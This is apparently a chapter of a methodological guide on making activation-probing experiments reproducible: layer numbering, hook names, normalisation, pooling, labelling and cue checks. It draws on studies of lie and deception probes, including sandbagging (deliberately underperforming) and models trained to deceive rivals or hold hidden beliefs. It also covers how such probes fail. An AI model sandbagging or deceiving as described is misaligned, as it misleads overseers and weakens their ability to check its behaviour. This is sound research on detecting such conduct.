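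Generated text is harder to reproduce. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the token with the highest logit, a tiny numerical error can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks, and everything after that token may differ. If this happens at one token in a thousand on average, a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance of diverging. Researchers who read activations from a model's own answers should save those answers as token IDs, so that others can run the model on the same text. This matters especially when a team generates text with a fast inference engine and then collects activations with another library, in which case the team should record the details of both.

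A record needs the numerical precision of the weights, the computation and the saved activations, because these can differ. TransformerLens loads models in 32-bit precision by default, whatever the precision of the original files, and lmprobe can store activations in 16 bits to save space. Quantisation compresses the weights to 8 or 4 bits by replacing them with coarser approximations. Methods round differently, so the record needs the quantisation method as well as the number of bits. The method can also affect whether a model loads at all. The old TransformerLens loader can't load 8-bit models, and it loads 4-bit ones only if they are Llama models quantised with one particular library.

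Another reason to record the hardware is that MPS, the system for running models on Apple's graphics chips, may give wrong results without any error message, according to a warning in the TransformerLens source code.

### A record that pins most of this

Assefa and Cho's *Hidden Commitment* (2026) shows how little space this takes. They study what small models do when two supplied documents contradict each other. For their main model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, they print the repository name and the full commit hash. The checkpoint can also process images, so they say they used only the text path.

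They specify where they intervene just as carefully. They fitted their direction on the input to layer 13, and they steer by editing the output of layer 12, so that layer 13 receives the changed vector. A reader who knew only "layer 13" might edit that layer's output instead, one layer too late. An appendix gives the prompt templates, with braces where the text of each example goes.

For their second model, Gemma 3 1B, they give the repository and the date on which they accessed it, but no hash. A reader can look up which commit was current on that date, but it is the right one only if the team downloaded the files that day. One instruction also appears in two wordings. In an example in the main text it is "explicitly describe the conflict before answering", while in the appendix it is "notify that in the response". The first may be just a paraphrase, but Noël's framings showed that wording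 can reverse a trend. One saved prompt with its token IDs would show which wording the model received.

### Models that outsiders cannot open

If a company probes a model that it never releases, nobody else can rerun the experiment. The company can still record an internal checkpoint name, the number of layers, the length of the vectors, the precision, the engine and the rendered prompts, and publish a cryptographic hash of the weight files. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but an auditor who later gets access can use it to confirm that the files are the same.

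With lmprobe, a team can upload activations and labels so that others can fit probes without the model. They can also recompute the AUROC, shuffle the labels, resample the examples and try other probes. They could repeat Noël's test with random signs if the release keeps the contrast pairs separate and includes every layer that the team searched. But without the model, they can't confirm that the activations came from the stated model and prompts, or run steering experiments.

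Outsiders depend on the company to run the probe on new prompts. They could write test examples, keep the labels to themselves and have the company return a score for each example. If the company first publishes a hash of the finished probe, it can't secretly refit the probe afterwards. Outsiders still have to trust that the company ran the probe as described, unless an auditor watches the run or carries it out on the company's machines.

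An API typically returns text but no activations, so users can't probe a model that is available only through one. Probing experiments still use such models, often as judges that label another model's answers. Assefa and Cho used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview this way and report its exact name, the access date, the temperature and the judging prompts. Google may change or withdraw a preview model, so those details may not be enough to repeat the labelling in a year. Saved answers and labels would still let a reader relabel the answers by hand or with another judge.

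The choice of judge can matter for borderline answers. When Assefa and Cho gave 13 of these to three judge models, all three agreed on only five. Clearer cases presumably cause less trouble, since Assefa and Cho corrected five of 1,500 labels for the Gemma model after a manual review.

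## Recording the layer and the tokens

Assefa and Cho stated whether they meant a layer's input or its output, but many papers write only something like "layer 14". Even if readers agree that this refers to the residual stream, it can mean at least three different vectors for the same token.

A layer number such as 14 is ambiguous, partly because programmers usually count from zero. Their layer 14 is the fifteenth, but a reader who counts from one will look at the fourteenth. The activation can also come from the layer's input or its output. The fourteenth layer's output is the fifteenth's input, so "layer 14" could mean any of three places: before the fourteenth layer, between the two, or after the fifteenth. From here on, a block is one attention step together with its MLP step, and block 0 is the first.

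### One model under several numbering systems

Hugging Face's Transformers library returns activations in an ordered list called `hidden_states`. According to *Model outputs*, in the documentation for version 5.10, the list contains the embedding output (the vectors that the model looks up before block 0), followed by one entry per block. The list for a model with 32 blocks therefore has 33 entries, and a user in the forum thread *Embeddings from llama2* reports the same number for a Llama 2 model.

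Researchers can also use hooks, functions that run when the model reaches a chosen place and can read or change the vector there. The table shows how the systems correspond for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 blocks. The older TransformerLens names still work in version 3 of the library.

| Place in the network | Hugging Face | PyTorch hook | TransformerLens | TransformerLens, older name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
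| Embedding output, input to block 0 | `hidden_states[0]` | input of `layers[0]` | `blocks.0.hook_in` | `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` |
| Output of block 0 | `hidden_states[1]` | output of `layers[0]` | `blocks.0.hook_out` | `blocks.0.hook_resid_post` |
| Output of block 13, input to block 14 | `hidden_states[14]` | output of `layers[13]` | `blocks.13.hook_out` | `blocks.13.hook_resid_post` |
| Output of block 14 | `hidden_states[15]` | output of `layers[14]` | `blocks.14.hook_out` | `blocks.14.hook_resid_post` |
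| Output of block 31 | `hidden_states[32]`, if the model leaves it raw | output of `layers[31]` | `blocks.31.hook_out` | `blocks.31.hook_resid_post` |
| After the final normalisation | `hidden_states[32]`, if the model normalises it | output of `norm` | separate hook | separate hook |

A script that fits a direction on `hidden_states[14]` and adds it at `blocks.14.hook_out` is one block too late. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of such a shift. Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's mathematics, including one for the output of block 26 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where block 27 is the last. When they added this vector after block 27 instead, accuracy fell. When they added it inside block 27, between attention and the MLP, it kept a little over half of its benefit. A new vector trained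 for that place inside the block matched the original's accuracy, so the loss there came from using the vector where it wasn't trained to work. This error may do more harm than usual at the end of the network, since no later block can process the vector.

The last two rows of the table are conditional because the documentation gives no general rule. Hugging Face warns that the final entry of `hidden_states` may not match the separate output `last_hidden_state`, because some models normalise or otherwise process the last vector before returning it. In *Last layer hidden state*, a user working with GPT-2 and version 3.1 asks whether the final entry comes before or after the last normalisation. This is easy to test by hooking the last block and comparing its output with the final entry. If they differ, the list doesn't contain the last block's raw output, and a layer sweep that uses the list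 will end with a processed vector when the earlier ones are raw.

Other libraries have their own conventions. One PaddleNLP decoder overwrites the final entry with its normalised version. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.training.model_output_utils*, some custom models put a single tensor in `hidden_states`, holding only the final vectors for the whole batch. With such a model, `hidden_states[14]` returns the last layer's activations for the fifteenth example in the batch.

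### Inside a block

Within a block, a probe can read the residual stream or what a single step adds to it. Suppose the activation is h = (2, −1, 0.5), as in the introduction, and attention adds (0.1, 0.3, −0.2). The residual stream is then (2.1, −0.7, 0.3). The introduction's probe gives a score of 1.35 for this total and 0.85 for the attention output alone. Both vectors have the same number of entries, so the code runs on either one.

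A probe on the MLP output of block 14 tests whether that step wrote the property into the residual stream, whereas a probe on the residual stream tests whether the property is present, even if an earlier block wrote it. A property can therefore peak at block 9 in MLP outputs and at block 20 in the residual stream.

TransformerLens' documentation gives conflicting descriptions of `attn.hook_out`. *TransformerBridge Model Structure* describes it as the residual stream after attention, but the table of names in *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module* describes it as the attention output and places the residual stream at `ln2.hook_in`, the input to the second normalisation. The second page documents the code, so it is probably the better guide to what a script receives. A user can check by subtracting the block's input from the vector at `ln2.hook_in` and seeing whether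 the result matches the vector at `attn.hook_out`.

The meaning of some hook names also depends on the architecture. According to the same code page, a model's adapter can make `hook_attn_out` point to a normalisation after attention. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* covers a design in which each block carries a stack of residual streams. In that design, `hook_in` returns the whole stack and `hook_resid_pre` returns only the active stream, although elsewhere the two names mean the same thing.

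Places inside a block can matter to a result. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, fitted structural probes, which use distances between word vectors to rebuild the syntax tree of a sentence. They read the residual stream after every change to it, which gives 26 places in a 12-block model such as GPT-2 or BERT. In all three models where they looked inside the blocks, the best place was between attention and the MLP. `hidden_states` has no entry for this place, so a team that relied on it would have reported a neighbouring layer as the best. (In GPT-J, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the place doesn't exist.)

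### Before or after normalisation

"The residual stream after block 8" is a normalised vector in BERT but an unnormalised one in GPT-2. BERT normalises the stream itself after each addition. In GPT-2, Llama and most recent language models, attention and the MLP each take a normalised copy of the stream as input, and the stream itself is left unnormalised.

Leaving normalisation out can make a result impossible to reproduce. A commenter on the LessWrong post *decoding intermediate activations in llama 2 7b* said they had skipped the normalisation at a layer's input and could match the post's numbers once they included it.

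Normalisation need not affect a probe's score much, though. Vigneaux and colleagues fitted their probes on GPT-2 using the raw vectors and then the normalised ones, and scored each probe by the share of syntactic links it recovered.

| Activations | Best score | Best of the 26 places |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.7755 | 16, after attention in block 7 |
| Normalised | 0.7741 | 15, the output of block 6 |

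Averaged over all places, normalising lowered the score by 0.005. The gap exceeded 0.015 only at the deepest places, where the raw vectors become much longer.

The gap is so small because the division by the spread is the only part of LayerNorm that a structural probe can't cancel or absorb. The probe uses only differences between vectors, so the learned offset cancels, and a linear map can absorb the learned scale and the subtraction of the mean. No fixed linear map can reproduce the division, because the spread differs from token to token.

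The comparison covers one small model and one task, and Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe at each place, so a difference of 0.0014 means nothing by itself. The comparison also doesn't carry over to mean-difference directions, where longer vectors have more influence. Suppose the negative examples average to zero and the two positive activations are (10, 0) and (0, 1). The raw direction is (5, 0.5). If each vector is first scaled to length one, as normalisation roughly does, the direction becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the cosine between the two directions is only 0.77.

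### Relative depth

To compare models with different numbers of blocks, researchers convert the layer into a fraction. One natural formula is

depth = k / N

where N is the number of blocks and k is how many of them the vector has passed through, which is also its index in `hidden_states`. The embedding is at 0 and the output of the last block at 1. steerkit's *Design notes*, the documentation of a tool for fitting steering vectors, uses k / (N + 1) instead, which saves the value 1 for the final normalisation. Others divide the block number by N. For the output of block 14 in a 32-block model, the three formulas give 0.469, 0.455 and 0.438.

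Converting a fractional depth back into a layer requires a rounding rule. A study described below reads activations at 27.5% of the depth of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 blocks, so the result is 7.7. The activations could come from entry 7, 8 or 9 of `hidden_states`, depending on whether the code rounds or truncates and whether it treats the result as a block number or as an index into `hidden_states`. A record should therefore give the layer and the conversion formula along with the fraction.

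steerkit presents relative depth as a way to compare layer curves between models, and cautions that it doesn't let anyone move a vector from one model to another. The same is true within a model. Sinii and colleagues followed the change that a steering vector caused as it passed through later blocks, and found that it soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors they had trained for those blocks.

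### Choosing a layer and publishing the rest

A team can fix the layer before seeing any results, for example because an earlier paper used it. This removes one way of flattering the result, but the layer may be a poor one for the new model. Otherwise the team sweeps, meaning that it fits a probe at every layer and compares them, and then picks the layer with the best validation score. (Which data may go into this choice is a matter for the section on splits.)

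Which layer is best depends on the measure. steerkit sweeps from the embedding to the final normalisation and computes an AUROC on held-out data for three kinds of direction at each layer. Users can then have a language model judge how strongly each of the top five layers steers the output, on 20 prompts of up to 60 tokens. The tool stores both measures and lets the user choose a layer by either, so readers can't tell from "we used the best layer" which measure was used, even if they know everything else about the experiment.

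Whatever the method, the record should include the score at every layer, because the peak alone hides a lot. Consider two invented probes.

| Block | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of probe A | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| AUROC of probe B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Both papers would report "layer 14, AUROC 0.82". With probe A, a reader who is off by one layer will get nearly the same number. A flat curve like A's made the best layer so unstable in Noël's reanalysis. Probe B's spike looks suspicious. Each block only adds to the residual stream, so information that is easy to read after block 14 would not normally be missing after blocks 13 and 15. The spike could be due to chance or a mislabelled file.

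The curve also provides a way to check that the code reads the intended layer and token. In many chat formats, every prompt ends with the same token. In a model like Llama, which handles word order inside attention and doesn't add it to the embedding, entry 0 of `hidden_states` at that token is the same vector for every example. A probe on identical vectors must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. If the AUROC is anything else, the code is reading a different layer or token from the one the team intended.

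A curve for a 32-block model is only 33 numbers, so a team should publish one for each dataset and pooling rule, with the layer axis labelled in one of the numbering systems above.

### Which tokens

A model produces one vector per token at each layer, but most probes need one value per example. A pooling rule reduces the token vectors to that one value, and using only a single token also counts as a pooling rule.

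| Pooling rule | What the probe reads | What the record must add |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The model just before it answers | Whether the chat template's markers count as part of the prompt |
| Answer token | The model once it has read the answer | Which token, if the answer has several |
| Mean over the response | All parts, in proportion to their length in tokens | Which tokens the code leaves out |
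| Maximum | The strongest signal anywhere | Whether the maximum is over scores or activations |
| Learned attention | The tokens that a fitted rule favours | The fitted rule |

Moving by one token can change what an experiment tests. A model generates its answer from the vector at the token just before the answer, so a probe there can test whether the model is about to answer "B". If the probe is applied to the answer token instead, the "B" is already in the input, and the probe may only be telling letters apart. In the Llama chat format described earlier, the last prompt token is a blank line, so a team that wants the last word of the question has to use an earlier token.

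steerkit uses the last token by default for models that generate text from left to right, on the grounds that only this token has access to everything before it. It recommends the mean for models like BERT, in which every token can attend to every other. Its documentation also describes a sensible precaution: the tool includes the pooling rule in the label of each saved set of activations, so that a later script can't load means by mistake when it expects last tokens.

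Learned attention pooling gives each token a weight that depends on its activation. In its simplest form, the probe has a second fitted vector q, and the weight of token t is

a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ exp(q·h_s)

where the sum runs over all tokens s in the text. The weights add up to 1, and the pooled activation is the weighted average of the h_t. This can find a short telling phrase in a long response, but q doubles the number of values to fit and can latch on to a quirk of the training format. The record needs q as well as the probe's weights, and a few examples showing where the attention falls would help readers judge it.

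A mask is the list of tokens that pooling leaves out, such as padding, template markers and the tokens that end a turn. Noël's twelve pipelines differed partly in their masks. The choice of mask matters for the start token, whose vector, c, is the same in every text because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In a mean over T tokens, the start token contributes c/T, which is larger in shorter texts, so a probe can use it to infer text length. In many models this effect is stronger because c has a much larger norm than other vectors. Masking the start token prevents the problem by leaving c out of the mean.

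Experiments on words also need a rule for handling words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. Vigneaux and colleagues matched tokens to words by their characters and took a weighted average of the tokens in each word. Other teams use the last token of the word.

### Averaging activations or scores

To score a response, a team can average its activations and apply the probe once, or apply the probe at every token and average the scores. For a linear probe these are the same:

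mean of (w·h_t + b) = w·(mean of h_t) + b

The equality holds for any fixed weights that add up to 1. It fails when a non-linear step comes between the activation and the average, most commonly the conversion of scores into probabilities. Suppose response A has two tokens with scores 4 and −1, and response B has two with scores 1 and 1.2. The mean scores are 1.5 and 1.1, so A ranks higher. Logistic regression converts A's scores to probabilities of 0.98 and 0.27, and B's to 0.73 and 0.77. The means are now 0.63 and 0.75, so B ranks higher. This change in order can change the AUROC.

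Scaling pooled activations to a fixed length also breaks the equality, and so does taking a maximum. Suppose w = (1, −1), b = 0, and the two tokens of a response have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3). Their scores are 3 and −3, so the maximum score is 3. The rule in steerkit takes the maximum of each entry across the tokens. This gives (3, 3), which scores 0 and is not the activation at either token.

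Even when the equality holds, it applies only to a probe that is already trained. Training a probe on one average per response generally gives different weights from training it on every token separately, where a response of 500 tokens counts as 500 examples. The team should record whether it averaged over tokens or used each token separately, both in training and in testing.

### A test of two pooling rules

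The most direct evidence that pooling matters for deception probes comes from a forum study of September 2026. Its author had earlier trained probes on honest and deceptive role-playing responses, then tested them on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives worse answers than it could. Both datasets came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and the models read these responses instead of writing their own. In all five models, the probes usually ranked deceptive responses below honest ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

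The author suspected that a mean over the whole response might have mostly picked up the format, because the role-playing responses were free dialogue and the sandbagging ones were structured multiple-choice answers. To test this, the author replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed template, "After considering the question, my answer is" followed by the original choice. In another version, the author only removed the XML-style tags from the original responses.

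In exploratory runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, removing the tags barely helped. A selection rule applied to the Llama data gave the final four response tokens as the alternative to pooling over the whole response. The author then froze the protocol and ran it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training a separate logistic-regression probe for each pooling rule. Each probe's training set was 287 role-playing responses, pooled in the same way as the test responses. Before training, the author centred the pooled activations and scaled them to length one. The mask excluded the prompt and the end-of-sequence token. The test set had 912 responses, each in its original form and in the template.

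| Pooling rule | Original responses | Fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Final four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same rewriting raised the AUROC under one rule and lowered it under the other. The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448 from resampling the 912 pairs. The probe is not a usable detector under either rule, but the choice of rule still affects what a team would conclude from the original responses. A team that averaged the whole response would conclude that the probe works backwards on sandbagging, while a team that used the last four tokens would find it slightly better than chance.

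The author later found a mistake in the training data. Some role-playing responses continue a reply that the prompt has already begun, but the code had started a new assistant message for them. After the correction, the whole-response AUROC rose from 0.218 to 0.419 and the four-token AUROC fell from 0.570 to 0.376, so the two changes differed by 0.395. The author presents this as a check made after the fact, and could not verify every detail of the original run because some records were missing.

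The study is a forum post, and it confirmed its result on only one model. That model is from the same family as one of the exploratory models and had also been used in the earlier transfer study. On Gemma, the template made almost no difference under whole-response pooling, so the pattern may not extend to other families. The interval treats the fitted probes as fixed, so it leaves out variation from retraining them.

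The design also doesn't show what caused the changes. Each pooling rule had its own probe, so the comparison varies the training as well as the tokens used. The template removes the reasoning that a response's label was based on, shortens the text and always puts the answer near the end, and any of these could be responsible. The questions came from two benchmarks, and knowing only which one a question belonged to gave an AUROC of 0.946. The opposite changes appeared within each benchmark too, but one contained only 21 deceptive examples and the other only 29 honest ones. These problems don't undermine the narrower point, which the author also makes, that the kind of probe, the layer and the AUROC don't specify the measurement unless the paper also reports which tokens went into it.

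### Wording that fixes a site

A site can fit in one line. For a single token:

> Residual stream, output of block 14 (blocks 0–31), before normalisation, last token of the full prompt including template markers.

For a pooled probe:

> Residual stream, output of block 14 (blocks 0–31), before normalisation, mean of activations over all response tokens except the end-of-sequence token.

The range of block numbers shows where the count starts and how many blocks the model has, so readers can calculate relative depth by any formula. "Output" rules out the neighbouring places, and "mean of activations" rules out averaging probabilities. If the team rescales the pooled vector, it should say so at the end of the line. The Hugging Face index, here `hidden_states[15]`, is optional, but it lets readers catch a mistake in the rest of the line.

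## Recording how the datasets were built

Readers can't judge what a probe learned without knowing how the team built the dataset, even if the record gives the probe's exact site. In the pooling study, a question's benchmark was almost enough to predict its label. A probe that scores high on such data may be detecting sandbagging or just the benchmark.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explained in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* why this problem is hard to avoid when the label is truth. Researchers can train only on statements they can label with confidence, which rules out debatable ones such as "France is hexagonal". The true statements that remain also tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify online and written in the style of Wikipedia. A probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" will score as well on these datasets as one that tracks truth.

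They used negation to demonstrate the problem. Following a method of Azaria and Mitchell, they trained small neural networks on activations from LLaMA 30B to classify statements as true or false, and tested them on a topic left out of training. They then tested the networks on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

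| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.826 | 0.821 | 0.810 |
| Negated facts, no negations in the training data | 0.408 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| Negated facts, after training on the original facts and on negations about companies | 0.526 | 0.568 | 0.601 |

A probe unaffected by the word "not" would score about 0.18 on the negated facts, because it would get wrong every fact it had classified correctly without the negation. The probes trained without negations scored higher than that but below chance, and those also trained on negations about companies scored only slightly above chance. The model is old and the probes were non-linear, so the numbers may not apply to current linear probes, but a truth dataset's record should still state how many negations it contains.

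### What the label means

The same answer can be a lie under one labelling rule and honest under another. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave three models personas such as a "staunch conspiracy theorist" and asked them factual questions. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They sampled five of the assistant's answers to each question to check this, and dropped the questions it got wrong. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) instead requires that the prompt instruct the model to deceive and that the model get something wrong that it otherwise gets right.

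Suppose the conspiracy theorist claims that the government faked the Moon landing. The claim is a lie under the first rule but not under the second, because the prompt doesn't instruct the model to deceive. Under a rule based on the persona's beliefs, it would be honest.

The dataset also needs separate columns for "false" and "deceptive". *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

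Rules that mention beliefs require evidence of what the model believes, and how a team gathers that evidence can affect the results. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) describes 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which the team verified by reading the models' written reasoning. Activation probes did much worse on these models than on models that lied because a prompt told them to. A judge that read the reasoning still did well, but Cooney attributes this partly to the verification, which favoured beliefs that show up in the reasoning. According to a forum post about the same work, also titled *Did you lie?*, there isn't adequate evidence for most existing models trained to lie that they believe the opposite of what they say.

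The record also has to state who or what labelled the data and how often the labels are right. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark invented names, dates and citations. A human agreed with 84% of 50 labels, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. When the team planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the model caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

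If the labeller made mistakes at random at these rates, a detector that was always right would have an AUROC of at most 0.82 against the resulting labels, whatever the share of invented entities. But Obeso and colleagues' linear probe scored 0.87 on Llama-3.3-70B, and a version that also trained an adapter scored 0.90. Either the labeller was more accurate on real answers than on planted errors, or its mistakes followed a pattern that the probes learned. The team counted entities with "insufficient information" as hallucinated, so one such pattern could be the mislabelling of obscure but real names. Checking more of the real answers by hand would help to settle this.

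### Pairs that differ in the context or in the answer

Contrast pairs can put the label in two different places. In a context-defined pair, the answer stays the same and the prompt changes:

> System: Answer honestly. Answer: "Comets orbit the sun." (label: honest)
>
> System: Answer dishonestly. Answer: "Comets orbit the sun." (label: dishonest)

Attention carries the system prompt into the answer's activations, so a probe can separate the classes by detecting the instruction. In this example it can't be detecting falsehood, because the "dishonest" answer is true.

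In a content-defined pair, the prompt stays the same and the answer changes:

> Question: Does the Earth travel around the Sun once each year? Answer: "Yes, it does." (label: true)
>
> Question: Does the Earth travel around the Sun once each year? Answer: "No, it doesn't." (label: false)

Here the instruction can't predict the label, but a probe could learn to tell "yes" from "no", or likely answers from unlikely ones. Balancing the questions so that "no" is correct half the time removes the first cue but not the second. Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar shortcut in probes trained on statements and their negations without truth labels. At the last layer, their probe gave plain statements an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, so it had learned to detect negation. It was 55% accurate at telling true statements from false ones.

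von Klinski and colleagues measured what happens when a prompt cue disappears. In their main dataset, each false answer follows a persona prompt and each true answer follows "You are a helpful assistant", so the system prompt alone predicts the label perfectly. They then put both answers after the persona prompt and scored the same probes again. The table gives the AUROCs for five probes on Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over 15 personas in the first two columns of results. The last column is a separate test of obedience, described below.

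| Training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instruction, same true fact (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest or deceptive instruction, then "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Same prompt, truthful or dishonest answer (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Request for a fact, true or false statement (after Marks and Bürger) | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
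| The same, plus questions with an instruction to answer falsely (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes fell below chance, while the three trained on different answers to the same prompt barely changed. But a probe from Zou and colleagues, also trained on honest and dishonest instructions, fell only from 0.921 to 0.824.

Sharing the persona prompt also makes the false answer both the one the model would have written and the one the prompt calls for. A probe that tracks likelihood or obedience would then rank the false answer above the true one, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing prompt cue alone.

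Each prompt in the obedience test contains a question such as "What is 7 + 6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks this instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. Seven of the eight earlier probe types scored below chance, including the one trained on answers to the same prompt. The exception, built from the single pair "Yes" and "No" in reply to "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956 on this test but 0.196 on the original persona data. With one pair, every difference between the two answers coincides with the label.

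### Labels that always coincide

If every answer given under an instruction to lie is false and every other answer is true, the labels "true" and "not instructed to lie" match on every example. In the single-author preprint *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game.

The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival, using letters that the prompt assigns at random on each trial. Suppose a team fits a truth probe on ally trials only. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal on those trials, so fitting the probe to predict either one gives the same w and b.

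On rival trials, the prescribed answer is 1 minus the true bit. Swapping the labels turns every comparison that a positive example won into one that it loses, so the same probe gives

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Suppose the probe scores two rival trials with bit 0 at 0.9 and 0.7, and two with bit 1 at 0.2 and 0.1. Its AUROC is 0 for the truth and 1 for the prescribed answer. A team that computed only the AUROC for the truth might conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

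Jayabahu tested this on several models trained with reinforcement learning to play the game. One set of truth probes was trained only on ally trials, and another was trained on both kinds with the true bit as the label. The table gives their AUROCs for truth on held-out rival trials at the final layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
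| Gemma-2-9B, three training seeds | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, larger training steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original training settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

For Gemma, the ally-fitted probe ranks the rival trials in almost exactly the wrong order, even though a linear probe can still recover the true bit. The models in the last two rows gave every rival the same answer, which is false about half the time, and their ally-fitted probes mostly tracked the truth. So the coincidence doesn't determine how a probe will behave on new data.

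Checking the probe on more ally trials doesn't show whether it works on rival trials. Jayabahu tested two probes on Llama-3.1-8B under one prompt, the first fitted on that prompt's ally trials and the second fitted under a different prompt. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986.

The probes fitted on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so these probes may just detect a copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. For an instructed Gemma model, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 at a later layer, which makes simple copying less likely. But no model in this version deceived rivals reliably. Jayabahu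 also doesn't claim that aliasing explains the probe failures other teams have reported.

Bürger and colleagues had described a closely related problem in 2024. According to Jayabahu's summary, a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements also reflects whether a statement is negated, and adding negated statements separates truth from negation.

Real datasets can come close to perfect aliasing. When half the examples carry an honest instruction and half a deceptive one, Jayabahu gives the share on which "told to deceive" and "lied" agree as

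agreement = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the rate of lying under that instruction. If a model lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 90% of the time when told to deceive, the agreement is 0.925. In a set of 200 examples, only 15 would distinguish lying from the instruction. A record should therefore give the four counts (told to be honest or to deceive, answered truly or falsely) so that readers can see how many examples separate the labels.

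von Klinski and colleagues separated truth from obedience by adding questions with an instruction to answer falsely. They supplied both answers and labelled each by whether it was factually correct. The two labels disagree in this third of the training data, which was enough for their probe to reach 1.000 on the obedience test. They designed the data for this purpose and call the result unsurprising. The improvement under the shared persona prompt is better evidence, although that test also reverses obedience.

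### Who wrote the text

A record should name the model or person who wrote each answer, with the generation prompt and sampling settings. When a model processes its own answer after the same prompt, it computes the same activations as when it wrote the answer, apart from rounding, so the activations contain no special trace of the text having been generated. Self-written text differs from other text because it is likely under the model and because the model actually gave it as an answer. If a false sentence came from elsewhere, the model only read it, so "the model lied" would be the wrong label.

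Probes for factual errors seem to work well on answers written by other models. Obeso and colleagues trained probes with adapters for five models and tested each on the other models' answers. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own answers. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B also did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as when trained on Mistral's own.

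In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) used only text that the probed model had not written. The model reads a document, a question and another model's answer, and a probe on its activations predicts whether the document supports the answer. They used RAGTruth, which has human labels for answers from six models. Leaving one of the six out of the training data changed the AUROC by at most about 0.02 on average, even when they also removed the test documents from the training data. All six models date from 2023, and the data come from one benchmark with one set of labelling conventions.

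*HalluPeer* (2026) reports a similar check for detectors that use only text, not activations. The detectors learned to find errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted into peer reviews, and using a different model to insert the errors usually changed the detectors' scores by 0.05 or less.

None of these studies tested lying, so they can't establish that a lie probe would carry over between writers in the same way. A second model can often recognise a factual error from the text alone, but whether a statement is a lie depends on what its writer believed. Even a model's own answers count as foreign text when they follow a different prompt from the one used to generate them, as in the shared-persona test, where the model wrote the true answers as an ordinary assistant. A probe that carries over between writers may still fail to carry over between datasets, where *Representation-based Broad Hallucination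 Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found near-random performance.

### Cue checks

A cue check measures how well something other than the intended property predicts the label. Most cue checks take little compute because they don't require running the model.

| Cue | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | AUROC of the number of tokens or characters | 0.664 on the RAGTruth test set |
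| Source or writer | Score each example by the share of positives from its source | About 0.72 for the six RAGTruth models |
| Format | Rewrite one class in the other's format and score it again | Devbunova's rewritten chat messages, most of which the probe took for evaluation |
| Keywords | Fit a classifier that sees only which words occur | Noël's word classifier, which was almost perfect |
| System prompt | Predict the label from the prompt alone | Perfect on the original persona data |

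The 0.72 is calculated from the rates that Rathmayr and colleagues published. GPT-4 made unsupported claims in 9.3% of its answers and Mistral-7B in 55.8%, so someone who knew only which model wrote each answer could rank the answers fairly well by how likely they were to contain unsupported claims.

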